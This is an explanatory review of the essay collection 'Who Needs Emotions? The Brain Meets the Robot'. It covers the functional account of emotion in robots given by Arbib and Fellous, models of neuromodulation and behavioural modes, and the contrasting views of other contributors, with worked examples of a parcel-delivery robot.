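# "Who Needs Emotions? The Brain Meets the Robot": Michael Arbib, Jean-Marc Fellous and their contributors on emotion in machines

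## The book, its editors and the question it asks

*Who Needs Emotions? The Brain Meets the Robot* is a collection of essays on whether a machine could have emotions and whether it would be better for having them. Oxford University Press published it in 2005 in its Series in Affective Science, where "affective" means relating to emotion and mood. Film and television had long since popularized the subject through HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Fellous and Arbib (2005) edited the book for researchers and graduate students and brought in seventeen other authors, most of whom study brains or build robots and software agents.

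The book has 399 pages and twelve chapters in four parts. "Perspective" has a short chapter by the editors and one by Ralph Adolphs on whether a robot could have emotions. In "Brains", Ann Kelley writes on the chemistry of emotion and motivation, Fellous and Joseph LeDoux on fear, Edmund Rolls on what emotions are and why we have them, and Marc Jeannerod on how people read one another's minds. "Robots", the longest part, has five chapters. Andrew Ortony, Donald Norman and William Revelle discuss what emotion contributes to effective functioning. Aaron Sloman, Ron Chrisley and Matthias Scheutz ask what architecture emotions require, meaning how an agent's information-processing parts are arranged and connected. Ronald Arkin describes robots modelled on animals, Cynthia Breazeal and Rodney Brooks discuss the functions of emotion in a robot, and Ranjit Nair, Milind Tambe and Stacy Marsella consider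 the role emotion might play in teams of agents. "Conclusions" is a single chapter by Arbib, "Beware the Passionate Robot".

The editors, Arbib and Fellous, also condensed the twelve-chapter book's ideas into *Emotions* (2004), an article for the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that sets out their own position. This report relies on that article for anything it attributes below to Arbib's closing chapter.

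The robotics journal *Robotica* reviewed *Who Needs Emotions?* (2006), as did *The Lancet Neurology* and *Philosophical Psychology*. The extracts that booksellers print are all praise. *The Lancet Neurology*'s reviewer called the book "an important contribution to the emerging field of emotional neurotechnology". Marion Ledwig, in *Philosophical Psychology*, recommended it for its insights into how the brain works with regard to emotion, and her reason, as quoted, concerns only the brain. Publishers choose such extracts to sell copies, so they are poor evidence of what the reviewers thought of the argument about robots.

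Michael Arbib is a brain theorist and cybernetician. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He took his doctorate in mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1963 under Norbert Wiener, who founded the field. As a student he also worked with Warren McCulloch, co-inventor of the artificial neural network. He established the Laboratory for Perceptual Robotics at the University of Massachusetts and moved to the University of Southern California in 1986. Much of his work consists of computational models of how animals see, find their way and act.

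As a computational neuroscientist, Jean-Marc Fellous studies the brain with mathematical and computer models. He moved from the Salk Institute to Duke University while the book was in preparation. He works mainly on neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, released widely in the brain, change the way many nerve cells work at the same time. Fellous (2004), in *From Human Emotions to Robot Emotions*, a keynote lecture to artificial intelligence researchers at Stanford, argued that an emotion is better understood as a changing pattern of neuromodulation than as the product of an "emotion centre", since the brain has no such centre. He acknowledged that he was not a roboticist and could only speculate about the design of robots.

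### Four questions in one title

The title combines at least four questions: whether a robot can show emotion, whether it can have emotion, whether it can feel emotion, and whether it would work better with emotion than without. They are easy to confuse because in people these things tend to occur together. Someone who is afraid usually looks, acts and feels afraid, and may be safer as a result.

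If a wheeled robot carrying parcels along a loading dock backs away from the ledge, we learn very little from the movement alone. A sensor under the bumper may have detected the drop and reversed the motors, as in a robot vacuum cleaner at the top of the stairs. The robot's software might also keep a running value for danger, with a high value favouring stopping and retreating over delivering and exploring. This is a motivation, a drive or bias that, like hunger in an animal, favours one group of actions over others.

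If the ledge also makes the robot suspend its delivery, point its cameras at the floor, and store the location so that it approaches more slowly the next day, then on Arbib and Fellous's account this is a candidate for internal emotion, which organises an agent's own behaviour through action selection, attention and learning. If the robot also sounds a shrill chirp and the worker walking behind it stops, the chirp is external emotion, meaning emotional expression that serves communication and social coordination. Feeling is different from both. It is the conscious experience of an emotion, which here would be what it is like for the robot to be near the edge, if it is like anything.

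In animals, Arbib and Fellous observe, the internal and external aspects evolved together. An engineer is under no such constraint, and could wire the chirp straight to the ledge sensor and leave out everything else, or build all the rest and omit the chirp. (In his lecture Fellous used the same pair of words in another sense. There an "external" emotion is one with an outside trigger or target, such as fear or anger, and an "internal" one, such as depression, may have neither. He thought that line blurry, because serotonin, for instance, bears both on depression and on social rank.)

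By 2004 there was little doubt that a robot could show emotion. Computer tutors and robot pets already used emotional expressions and postures that made them easier to deal with. Whether a robot could have emotions was still open to argument, because a robot that gets on well with people needs a model of their emotions as well as a repertoire of facial expressions. Arbib and Fellous note that some would take sufficient social skill to entail that the robot has emotions, while others would distinguish having a model of someone else's emotions from having emotions oneself. The second group seems right, because a program could predict very accurately when a customer will lose his temper without anything in its own workings that resembles anger.

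Whether a robot can have emotion depends on what one requires of an emotion. Fellous compares the robot to a patient with a mechanical pump in his chest who, when asked whether he has a heart, will answer that he has an artificial one. Fellous grants that simulating a heart on a computer is different from being a heart, but the implanted device does the job. In the same way, he argues, a machine that carried out the functions of emotion with enough sophistication would have robot emotions. The comparison is persuasive about function, but many people think there is more to emotion than what it does, while hardly anyone thinks this about hearts.

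The further ingredient is feeling. Arbib and Fellous say that they have no criterion for deciding that a robot has feelings, so they will treat emotions by their function. Fellous calls the understanding of feelings a special case of the mind-body problem, the question of how conscious experience relates to physical processes. He also cites work by LeDoux and others for the claim that one can understand emotional behaviour without first understanding feelings. This is a reasonable way to start research, but it leaves the question of feeling unanswered, and much of what people want to know about a machine's moral status (whether its interests count morally for its own sake) depends on the answer.

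The last question, whether a robot would work better with emotion, is about engineering, and it is the one the title most naturally suggests. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, raised a strong version of it in 1986 when he asked whether machines could be intelligent without any emotions. Neither editor goes so far. Fellous says that not all robots need emotions, and both editors give the example of a driver whose anger in a traffic jam helps no one. Similarly, the parcel robot could fail to deliver anything if its danger value rose so readily that it stayed away from the ledge all day.

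### Definitions and inventions

The six-page opening chapter, Fellous and Arbib's "'Edison' and 'Russell'" (2005), is subtitled "Definitions versus Inventions in the Analysis of Emotion". The names presumably refer to Thomas Edison, the inventor, and Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and logician. The contrast is between building a machine with something like emotion to see what comes of it and first trying to define emotion.

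Arkin, who ran a robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is firmly with the inventors. In *Moving Up the Food Chain*, he calls "emotions" a nebulous and relatively unscientific term, and describes most roboticists as pragmatic and somewhat irreverent towards biology. He would rather ask what a robot with emotions, however defined, could do that an unemotional robot could not. He sees two possible gains. Emotions might help a robot survive, because a critical situation often leaves no time for deliberation and an emotion can alter the response directly. They might also help it interact with people, who deal more easily with a machine that reacts in familiar ways. Arkin attributes this to a limitation of humans, whom the designer cannot reprogram.

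When pressed, Arkin, speaking as a roboticist, defines emotions as the subset of motivations that support an agent's survival in a complex world. In his account, emotions adjust behaviour that is already under way, whereas motivations can also lead an agent, or at least a human, to form and pursue concrete goals, for example by working out a strategy for getting food. Arbib and Fellous distinguish the two differently, likening motivation to a bias towards one group of strategies and emotion to the way such biases interact with subtler computations.

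The difference matters more than Arkin's impatience with definitions would suggest. A single "fear" variable in a robot's software could be an emotion by his definition and only a motivation by theirs, and running the robot again wouldn't settle which it was. Building a robot does add precision, because a programmer who gives it fear has to decide what triggers the fear, how strong it gets and when it stops. Arbib and Fellous expect this discipline to eventually enrich the vocabulary for motivation and emotion in animals and people as well.

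Fellous, like the roboticists, puts off defining emotion. He begins with what emotions are for, hoping that this will inform an account of what they are. He also warns about his own method, saying that finding a function for something is often just a matter of being clever and that a formulation that explains everything gives no insight.

### The machines in view around 2004

The robots available to the contributors were simple, and most had been built either to interact with people or to behave like a particular animal. Breazeal built Kismet, the best known of the sociable robots, at MIT in the 1990s. It was a robot head with cameras, microphones and movable ears, eyebrows, eyelids and lips, and it conveyed an emotional state through facial expression, gaze and tone of voice. People were meant to treat it roughly as a caregiver treats an infant. Breazeal has said that Kismet is not conscious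 and so does not have feelings.

Sony's AIBO was a commercial dog-like entertainment robot that could speak. Arkin and his colleagues drew on ethology, the study of animal behaviour in natural settings, and especially on its findings about dogs, to work out how such a robot might bond with its owner. Kismet and AIBO are both relevant mainly to external emotion, because their effect on the people around them depended on what those people could see and hear.

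The insect-like robots relate to the internal side of emotion. The idea behind them dates from 1939, when the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed, as a thought experiment, a "schematic sowbug", a simple creature that would move about in search of food. Tolman treated its behaviour as a function of five inputs: the stimuli around it, its physiological drive, its heredity, its past training and its age. Hunger made the creature readier to turn towards a stimulus and to move forward, so the same piece of food would draw a hungry sowbug more strongly than a fed one. Arkin regards this as the first description of a behaviour-based robot, one whose conduct comes from several simple behaviours running in parallel. Some sixty years later Yoichiro Endo, working with Arkin, put part of the design into a real robot. In simulation, the program learned to treat objects of one colour as food and to avoid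 objects of another.

A more developed case is the robot mantis, a joint project of Georgia Tech and the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México. The researchers modelled four behaviours of the praying mantis: catching prey, avoiding predators, mating, and searching for a suitable place to live. Their model draws on schema theory, to which Arbib had contributed. In this theory, behaviour is the joint product of many small units, each with its own inputs and level of activation. The team ran the controller on a small six-legged robot that responded to colour. Green objects stood for predators and purple ones for mates. An orange object counted as a hiding place if it was at least twice as tall as it was wide, and otherwise as prey.

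The software kept three numbers, for hunger, fear and sex drive, which all began at zero. Hunger and sex drive rose steadily with time, hunger twice as fast. When the robot reached prey or a mate, the matching number went back to zero. Fear stayed at zero unless a predator was in view, when it jumped to a fixed high value. These numbers set the strength of each behaviour, so the robot headed for prey when it was hungry and ignored it when sated. In one run the robot stood still while a green object was in sight. After the experimenters removed the object, the robot went to the prey, then walked past it towards the mate.

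Arkin claims only that the robot's internal state, as well as the scene in front of its camera, now helped determine its behavior. He allows that some of the variables might be construed as emotions, but is reluctant to say so because the term is so loose. His reluctance is justified, because the editors' sense of internal emotion covers action selection, attention and learning, and the fear variable serves only action selection. The mantis robot's fear also ended the instant the green object left the picture, whereas Fellous stresses that human emotions often outlast their triggers, and advises designers to give a robot's emotions a time course of their own.

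## Arbib and Fellous: emotion defined by what it does

Arbib and Fellous wanted an account of emotion that covers much more than the mantis robot's fear variable and also applies to a machine with no animal ancestors. They survey what emotion does in human and animal brains, then leave out the chemistry and the evolutionary history. Their functional account defines emotion by what it does in an agent, whatever the agent is made of and whether or not it feels anything.

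Arbib and Fellous leave feeling out because they have no criterion for deciding whether a robot feels. We judge other people's feelings by what they tell us and how closely they resemble us, but a robot's report that it is frightened may be a line its programmer wrote, and its internal workings are very unlike ours. Fellous defines feelings as the subclass of emotions that may involve some form of consciousness or perceived feedback from the body, so an agent can by definition have an emotion without feeling it. Readers who think feeling is essential to fear will object, and the editors offer them no argument that should change their minds.

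Both editors think that external and internal emotion communicate simplified information with a high impact. A scream changes what listeners do next, even though it carries no information about the cause for alarm. Fellous explains that this is hard to achieve because shortening a message makes it easier to misread, while giving it more force usually takes more detail. He suggests that emotions evolved to manage this trade-off, both between animals and between the parts of one brain.

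### The biology behind the account

Neuromodulation is the brain's internal counterpart of the scream. A few specialised clusters of cells release chemicals as a crude signal, but each nerve cell has its own mixture of receptors, so one release can affect different cells differently, over periods from milliseconds to hours. Fellous's example is norepinephrine. Ordinarily, one area of the cortex can drive another only by recruiting many of its cells with careful timing. A diffuse release of norepinephrine changes how excitable the cells are, so the first area can then drive the second easily.

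Arbib and Fellous summarise the three neuromodulatory systems that Kelley (2005) concentrates on in *Neurochemical Networks Encoding Emotion and Motivation*. Dopamine plays a part in movement, the pursuit of rewards and learning. Dopamine cells in monkeys fire in response to predicted rewards, and the prefrontal cortex needs dopamine receptors to hold information in memory while using it to guide behaviour. Serotonin affects social status and aggression in crustaceans, and in primates it also helps to control negative mood. Opioids relieve pain and promote attachment. When a young animal separated from its mother calls in distress, drugs that activate its opioid receptors reduce the distress and drugs that block them increase it. None of the three chemicals corresponds to a single emotion, and dopamine's role extends from basic drives to working memory, so it is hard to separate an emotional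 part of the brain from a thinking part.

In *Toward Basic Principles for Emotional Processing: What the Fearful Brain Tells the Robot*, Fellous and LeDoux (2005) use fear as their case study. LeDoux had spent years tracing how the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, contributes to fear. Its connections with the thalamus, a relay station for the senses, and with the cortex allow both a fast response and a more refined one that draws on memory and detailed perception. A walker can therefore jump back from a curved stick before seeing that it is not a snake. The prefrontal cortex also sends signals back to the amygdala, so thinking can regulate fear as well as be disturbed by it.

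Fellous describes one way fear could arise. The amygdala, acting as a danger detector, matches a pattern in sensory input and triggers neuromodulatory signals. These push the brain towards an "attractor", a pattern of neuromodulation that tends to persist once established. Planning areas become less excitable, while the pathway from the thalamus to the amygdala transmits more readily. Fellous identifies fear with this whole pattern, of which the amygdala's activity is only one part.

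A robot could imitate neuromodulation by broadcasting signals to many processes at once, with a specific effect on each. In the parcel robot, a rising danger signal might slow the wheels, speed up the camera and shorten the route planner's search. Fellous suggests building such control into the robot's operating system and letting every process influence the signal in return, though he admits that the suggestion is vague.

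### From animals to robots

Fellous's main argument that robots can have emotions starts from animals. Species close to us resemble us in behaviour, expressions and brains, so he sees no reason to deny that they have emotions, at least functionally. He then considers whether emotion disappears below some point on the evolutionary scale. If it did, biologists could compare the first species that had emotions with its predecessor, and the difference would be the essential ingredient of emotion. Evolution is gradual and does not seem to work like that, so he concludes that even frogs have frog-emotions. Fear helps both frogs and people protect themselves and escape, and in both it is accompanied by the release of stress hormones, although much of the mechanism differs.

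This step is weak, because eyes evolved gradually too, and it doesn't follow that every animal can see. Chemistry gives Fellous better support. *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems* (2009) draws on Arbib and Fellous's point that the same neuromodulators occur throughout the animal kingdom, and infers that the foundations of emotion-like regulation came before logical reasoning and sophisticated social life.

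Fellous acknowledges that robots are unrelated to animals, so an argument from common descent does not apply to them. He relies instead on the idea that a function can stay the same while the mechanism changes. On this view, a robot built on the principles of an emotion would have a robot-emotion in the same sense that a frog has a frog-emotion. Frogs are only modest evidence for this, because they have nerve cells and stress hormones and robots have neither. The artificial heart is a closer parallel, because it does its job without any living tissue.

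LeDoux later became more cautious about animals. In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* (2012), he proposed that researchers focus on the survival circuits and functions that humans share with other species, rather than on whether other animals have the emotions that people consciously feel. Fellous could accept this proposal and keep nearly all of his functional argument, but "frog-fear" might be a misleading name for what the frog has.

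### S-RETIC and the idea of a mode

Arbib and Fellous needed a more abstract account of emotion than a list of human emotions to say what a robot's emotions would consist of. Appraisal theory, a branch of psychology, provides such a list and tries to specify which judgements about a situation evoke which emotion. They consider it a good source of algorithms for simulating the appearance of human emotion. But many robots will never deal with people. A robot's ecological niche is the set of tasks it has to perform, and if it has a reliable power supply and a factory to make its successors, it has no need to hunt or mate.

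They turned to S-RETIC, a computer model that Kilmer, McCulloch and Blum published in 1969. (Arbib had worked with McCulloch as a student.) It represents the reticular formation, a network of cells in the core of the brainstem. In *The Command and Control System of the Vertebrates*, a short text for a 1965 congress, McCulloch and Kilmer credited this core with the power "to commit the whole animal to one mode of behavior". A mode is a broad class of behaviour, such as fleeing or feeding, to which an agent commits before it chooses a particular act. McCulloch thought that vertebrates had about 25 modes, all mutually incompatible.

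The model is a stack of modules, each with a slightly different selection of inputs from the senses. Humphries, Gurney and Prescott (2005), in *Is there an integrative center in the vertebrate brain-stem?*, set out the mathematics of a version that Kilmer revised in 1997. Every module gives each mode a score by the formula

q = (x² + Γ(a² + b²)) / (1 + 2Γ)

where x is the support for that mode from the module's own senses, and a and b are the values that two other modules currently give it. The module then divides each score by the total, so that its values for all the modes add up to 1. Γ is the weight on the other modules' values. It starts at 0 and rises by 0.25 at each step to a maximum of 2, so the modules begin independently and influence one another more as time goes on.

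Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two modes and that one module's senses support feeding at 0.6 and fleeing at 0.3. The two modules connected to it rate fleeing at 0.9 and 0.8, and feeding at 0.1 and 0.2. With these inputs, the module rates fleeing at 0.2 when Γ is 0 and at 0.87 when Γ is 2. In a version with twelve modules, the animal commits to a mode once at least ten modules rate it at 0.51 or more and at least ten rate each of the others at 0.49 or less. No module is permanently in charge. McCulloch and Kilmer called this "redundancy of potential command", meaning that the modules with the relevant information have authority.

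Humphries and colleagues also used the model to control a robot, apparently for the first time. The robot had four actions to choose from and ran out of energy in 500 seconds unless it stopped on coloured tiles to recharge. In simulation, the original model kept it going for little more than 500 seconds, about as long as choosing at random. A simple rule of always taking the most urgent action averaged 18,972 seconds. The researchers then rearranged the connections between senses and modules using a genetic algorithm, which improves a design through repeated selection and random change. With the best arrangement, the robot lasted 105,023 seconds on average. They had not optimised the simple rule in the same way, so the comparison favours the model somewhat. Still, consensus among modules appears to help little unless the right senses feed the right modules. Each mode was a single action,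 so the experiment did not test whether choosing a mode narrows the search for a strategy, which was the advantage that interested Arbib.

Arbib (2005), in *Beware the Passionate Robot*, suggested that modes might be akin to robot emotions, or at least to motivational systems. He imagines a robot with a set of basic functions that compete for control. For each function, a perceptual schema evaluates the current situation and assigns an urgency level to the relevant actions. A motivational system adjusts this competition to the context by raising the urgency of one function and lowering that of others. Arbib and Fellous then generalise the idea of a mode to any group of tasks with many strategies in it. The robot first picks a mode, then a strategy within it.

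### A worked example

In this invented example, the parcel robot has four modes (deliver, recharge, retreat and assist a worker) with ten strategies in each. Scoring every strategy takes 40 evaluations, but comparing the four modes first and then scoring only the ten strategies in the winning mode takes 14. The difference grows with the number of modes and strategies, because the robot adds the number of modes to the number of strategies per mode instead of multiplying them. With ten modes of a hundred strategies each, it would make 110 evaluations instead of 1,000.

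The robot is near the ledge, and its sensors produce the urgency levels in the table. It multiplies each level by a weight that depends on the context, here whether the floor is dry or wet.

| Mode | Urgency | Weight when dry | Result when dry | Weight when wet | Result when wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Recharge | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Retreat | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
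| Assist | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The robot delivers on a dry floor but retreats on a wet one because the weights have changed, even though the urgency levels are the same.

Suppose the best of the ten ways to retreat, backing up against the wall, scores 7 out of 10. One of the ten ways to deliver is to take a ramp to the left, which would get the robot away from the ledge and the parcel to its destination, and would score 9. The robot has committed to retreating, so it never scores the ramp. Arbib and Fellous foresee this problem and say a good design must balance fast commitment against subtler processes that check a strategy before the robot fully commits to it. If the robot also scored the strategies in the runner-up mode, it would find the ramp after 24 evaluations, still well short of 40. But it would miss any better strategy in the other two modes.

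In this example, motivation is the set of weights that favours one mode over another. Emotion is the way those weights interact with the slower check, so no single number in the program is the robot's fear. The interaction determines, for instance, whether doubling the weight on retreating leaves time to look at the ramp, and whether a score of 9 can reverse a commitment the robot has already made.

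The saving depends on the robot being able to judge a whole mode about as easily as one strategy. If it had to examine all ten ways of retreating to tell how promising retreat was, it would save nothing.

Modes also make the robot easier to work with. It can announce which of four modes it is in with two bits, while identifying one of forty strategies would take six. A worker who hears the chirp for "retreat" can stop at once without knowing which way the robot will go. Arbib and Fellous connect their two senses of emotion in this way, since the modes a robot uses in its own decisions also give it something brief and useful to communicate.

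### How emotion does harm

On this account, emotion can do harm in two opposite ways. First, fast commitment can overwhelm analysis. If a wet floor multiplied the weight on retreat by ten and also cancelled the check, the robot would back away from every damp patch and never consider the ramp. People have a similar weakness. Fear tends to focus attention on local details, while people in a good mood tend to see the bigger picture. A frightened person staring at the edge is therefore less likely to notice a ramp off to one side.

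The other is that worry prevents a fast response when the agent needs one. Suppose the danger signal lengthened the check instead, so that the robot scored all forty strategies and then rescored them because the first result was close. If a forklift is approaching, a mediocre strategy now is better than the best one three seconds later.

Arbib and Fellous do not explain how these failures would look in a computer, and they give no rule for how long a check should last. The missing rule is a large omission because the right length depends on how fast the situation is changing, which the robot also has to estimate. Fellous thinks some misfiring may be unavoidable, because a system with many stable states will occasionally fall into one that does not suit the situation. He regards rage as a small evolutionary drawback of being able to express fear and act on it in danger.

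### Does a scheduler have emotions?

A computer's operating system has a scheduler that decides which program runs next. It ranks tasks by priority and changes the ranking when something urgent comes up. If emotion is whatever organises an agent's behaviour in this way, the scheduler seems to count as emotion. Arbib and Fellous leave themselves open to this objection by describing mobilising resources and ranking behaviours as "operating-system-like tasks". Scheutz (2002), later one of the book's contributors, had already warned that researchers hinder attempts to understand emotion when they attach emotion labels to the states of artificial agents prematurely and without justification.

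Fellous replies that some computers and robots already perform several of the functions of emotion, but he calls these "engineering hacks" because they have little to do with one another. A robot's facial expression, for example, does not arise from how the robot allocates its resources. He thinks the design of an emotional system begins when an engineer makes the functions interact so that each works better. An ordinary scheduler does not meet this standard, because it has the biases that Arbib and Fellous call motivation but no subtler evaluation for them to interact with.

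A mobile phone is a harder case. When it overheats, it slows its processor, dims its screen, stops charging and displays a warning. One simple signal has wide effects inside the phone and also produces a message for the owner. The phone may learn nothing from this, but an engineer could easily add a routine that remembered which programs had caused the overheating, and few people would say that this gave the phone an emotion. A stricter definition might require a mechanism linked to the agent's bodily states, a condition that *Is It Necessary to Integrate Evo-Devo to the Analysis and Construction* attributes to Arbib and Fellous among others. Arbib and Fellous's own article sets no such condition, and the condition would not exclude the phone anyway, since temperature is a bodily state if a phone has any.

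So the definition includes some simple machines. The editors could accept this, as Fellous accepts frog-emotions, and say that emotion comes in degrees. That position is consistent, but then we don't learn much about a robot from being told that it has emotions in this sense. Neuroscientists have not settled the vocabulary for living brains either. The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (2025) reports that some insist on the term "affective state" for what their colleagues call an emotion.

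### Pessoa's objection

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa thinks that roboticists give emotion too small a role. MindBlog's *Do intelligent robots need emotion?* (2017) reprints passages from his essay in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, which had earlier published the editors' article. He objects to adding an emotion module to an otherwise complete robot. He accepts that emotion can be viewed as a biasing mechanism but considers this view "too limited". He argues that emotion in the brain is intertwined with perception, cognition, motivation and action, so a robot's emotional and motivational variables should influence, and be influenced by, every component.

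Fellous had said much of this in 2004, when he advised designers not to make emotion a separate module. He held that the same brain structures carry out both emotion and cognition, with "emotion" referring to their state of neuromodulation and "cognition" to the information they are processing. Pessoa's objection is therefore weak against broadcast signals that every process can both receive and influence. It is stronger against competing modes, where the weights change four totals but not the scores of individual strategies. In a fully integrated parcel robot, danger would affect the score of every strategy, and the ramp would stand out as a safe way to deliver. But the robot would have to score all forty strategies to find this out, and would lose the time that modes save.

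How much integration a robot needs also depends on what it is for. Pessoa wants robots that act like people. He returned to the subject in *Modeling emotion for human-like behavior in future intelligent robots* (2020), an opinion paper that covers social robotics, robots modelled on nervous systems, and affective computing (the design of machines that recognise, display or simulate emotion). It finds that existing proposals draw too little on evidence from neuroscience. Arbib and Fellous instead want a definition broad enough to include robots whose emotions are nothing like ours, and differing from the human brain is not necessarily a fault in such a robot.

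Pessoa also holds that intelligent robots do need emotion, which neither editor asserts. In *Robot cognition requires machines that both think and feel*, Pessoa (2018) gives the example of a car that breaks down in the desert in the hottest part of the day. The driver needs a quick fix, and emotion supplies the urgency. *Getting Emotional* (2018), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, criticizes his examples as unconvincing and questions why a robot on Mars would need emotion to plan a route or choose between priorities. On the functional account, whether a robot has emotion depends on how it reaches its choice. A program that lists the possible repairs to the car, with the time each takes, and picks the quickest has shown no emotion. It would at least be a candidate for having emotion if the rising heat made it cut its search short, turn its cameras to the radiator hose and form a lasting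 memory of the episode.

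## What the other contributors think a robot would need

Arbib and Fellous define emotion by what it does, so whether a robot has one doesn't depend on how much it resembles an animal. Most of the other contributors ask for something more. Adolphs wants the robot's workings to resemble ours, Rolls looks for rewards and punishments, and Ortony, Norman and Revelle reserve full emotion for agents that can reflect on their own states. Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz think nobody can say whether a robot has emotions until someone specifies its architecture. The builders (Arkin, and Breazeal and Brooks) care less about what would make a robot's emotion genuine than about what it would be useful for.

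### Behaviour that fools an observer

Adolphs (2005), in *Could a Robot Have Emotions?*, argues that to have emotions, a robot would need more than behaviour that convinces onlookers. Its internal architecture would also have to be like ours in the relevant respects. An actor, for example, can tremble on stage without being afraid. Similarly, most people would probably not call a robot afraid if its frightened face came from a recording that an operator played whenever someone shouted, however lifelike the face was.

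It is hard to say which respects are relevant. No robot qualifies if they include having nerve cells, but a robot built to Arbib and Fellous's plan might if they include only the way the parts affect one another. Adolphs's later work supports the more permissive reading. Adolphs and Andler (2018), in *Emotions Are Functional States*, define emotions by their function and distinguish them from feelings. In *How should neuroscience study emotions?*, Adolphs also separates the emotional state from our ability to attribute emotions to others, so a visitor's description of a robot as frightened is better evidence of how the visitor attributes emotions than of the robot's own state.

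Adolphs is still unsure about emotion in machines. In *A Science of Emotion without Feelings*, published in Emotion Researcher, he expects mathematical models of how the brain controls behaviour to capture at least part of what an emotion does. One such model treats mood as the momentum built up over a run of unexpected outcomes. But he finds it unclear what status an emotion has inside a computational model, and the same doubt would apply to a robot running one.

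### Rewards and punishers

Rolls would ask what the robot works for, because *What Are Emotional States, and What Are Their Functions?* defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers elicit and that have particular functions. A reward is anything an animal will work to obtain, and a punisher is anything it will work to escape or avoid. Losing an expected reward also elicits emotion, which may be anger if the animal can do something about the loss, or sadness or grief if it can't. More recently, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) distinguished motivation, the state of an animal seeking a reward, from emotion, the state that follows when the reward arrives or fails to arrive.

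Suppose the parcel robot learns by trial and error and earns a point for each delivery. It finds the usual door locked, and missing the expected point puts it into a state in which it tries other doors more persistently. That state could reasonably be called frustration in Rolls's sense. The case is weaker for the robot mantis, because it followed a fixed rule to approach its orange "prey" and never had to learn an action to obtain it.

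This definition is useful because an experimenter can apply it without asking anyone how they feel. If a rat presses a lever for sugar, that shows sugar is a reward. The drawback is that a program that learns backgammon from wins and losses also comes close to having emotions under it. Rolls can accept this more easily than most because he treats conscious feeling separately, and he gives it its own theory of consciousness in *Precis of Emotion and Decision Making Explained* (Rolls, 2014).

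In *Reward and punishment*, the Times Higher Education reviewer found Rolls's scheme somewhat arbitrary, citing the tannin in red wine, which lovers of Cabernet count as a reward. Rolls can easily answer that a reward is whatever a particular individual will work for. The reviewer also raised respect and grudging admiration, which are harder for Rolls to explain because it isn't obvious which reward or punisher elicits grudging admiration for a rival.

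### Reacting, performing and reflecting

In *Affect and Proto-affect in Effective Functioning*, Ortony, Norman and Revelle (2003) describe three levels of processing, each with its own kind of affect. They use "affect" for any state that involves positive or negative value.

At the reactive level, an organism matches simple patterns and approaches or withdraws. The only affect is "proto-affect", a positive or negative value for each stimulus. When a baby grimaces and spits out something bitter, this level involves only the negative value, the urge to expel the substance, and the spitting, although the baby looks disgusted to us. The urge stops when its cue does, as the mantis robot's fear did.

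The routine level carries out well-learned skills, including most of what a driver does on a familiar road. It adds expectations, so an organism can respond to what may happen as well as what is happening. This gives four "primitive emotions", which are good and bad feelings about something present and good and bad feelings about something possible. According to Ortony and colleagues, the fear that Fellous and LeDoux study belongs at this level. Urges at this level persist after the cue has gone.

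Full emotions occur only at the reflective level, where an organism can examine its own states, work out their causes and imagine alternatives. This level receives nothing directly from the senses and does not move the body, and can only strengthen or weaken activity at the other levels. A primitive bad feeling about a possible harm can become relief here if the harm does not come, or something like dismay if it does.

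One of the three illustrates the difference with an experience in tropical Africa. He was driving slowly across a dried-up river bed with the windows open when the car disturbed a huge crocodile. He braked, leaned across the empty passenger seat and frantically wound up the window on the crocodile's side, then wound up his own and drove on. He realised how terrified he was only after he had left the river bed. Ortony and colleagues take this to show that he felt primitive fear first and the full emotion later, when he reflected on his racing heart and what he had done. If so, the full emotion came too late to protect him. It might have helped him plan a safer route the next day, but a robot that needed only to escape immediate danger could do without it.

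In this scheme, a robot vacuum cleaner operates at the reactive level, and an expert system, a program that does skilled work in one narrow field, operates at the routine level. HAL's "I'm afraid, Dave" would be reflective if it came from HAL considering its own state. In 2003, Ortony and colleagues doubted that any real machine operated at the reflective level.

They nevertheless think that a robot would benefit from affect. Affect condenses many events into one or two states. Any number of disappointed expectations produce the same displeasure, which then adjusts the robot's attention, motivation and behaviour together. Affect also marks what is important enough to remember. An animal whose resting state is slightly positive will explore when nothing demands its attention. They regard this as the basis of curiosity and recommend it for robots.

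However, they define emotions as interpreted feelings, and feelings as read-outs of the brain's registration of bodily changes, which makes feeling necessary for emotion. They also say that nobody knows how to make an inanimate artifact experience a bodily change, and they discuss only the usefulness of affect. Taken strictly, these claims mean that nobody yet knows how to build a robot with a full emotion, however well it reflects. To avoid this conclusion, they would have to count a robot's read-out of its own battery and motors as a feeling whether or not the robot experienced anything.

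### Three layers and an alarm

Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz also divide the mind into three layers, but for a different purpose. People use "emotion" for a moment's fright, dread of next week's exam and grief that lasts for years, and these states need different mechanisms. Anyone who asks whether a robot could have emotions, without saying what is inside it, is therefore asking several questions at once.

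In their architecture, the reactive layer responds to present conditions without comparing alternatives, as when the parcel robot's motors reverse at the ledge. The deliberative layer represents and compares situations that do not yet exist, for instance by working out where the ramp would lead. The meta-management layer monitors and partly controls the robot's other processes. It might detect that the planner had compared the same two routes forty times and direct it to another task. Ortony, Norman and Revelle's scheme also has three levels, but they do not match these layers, because it places deliberative planning at the reflective level.

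An alarm system operates alongside the layers. Deliberation may take more time than the robot has, so the alarm system uses fast pattern recognition on information from all over the architecture and can redirect any part of it. If a forklift came round the corner, the alarm system could immediately stop the wheels, abandon the route plan and turn the cameras. Because it has to be fast, it is crude, and it will sometimes mistake a shadow for a danger and interrupt useful work.

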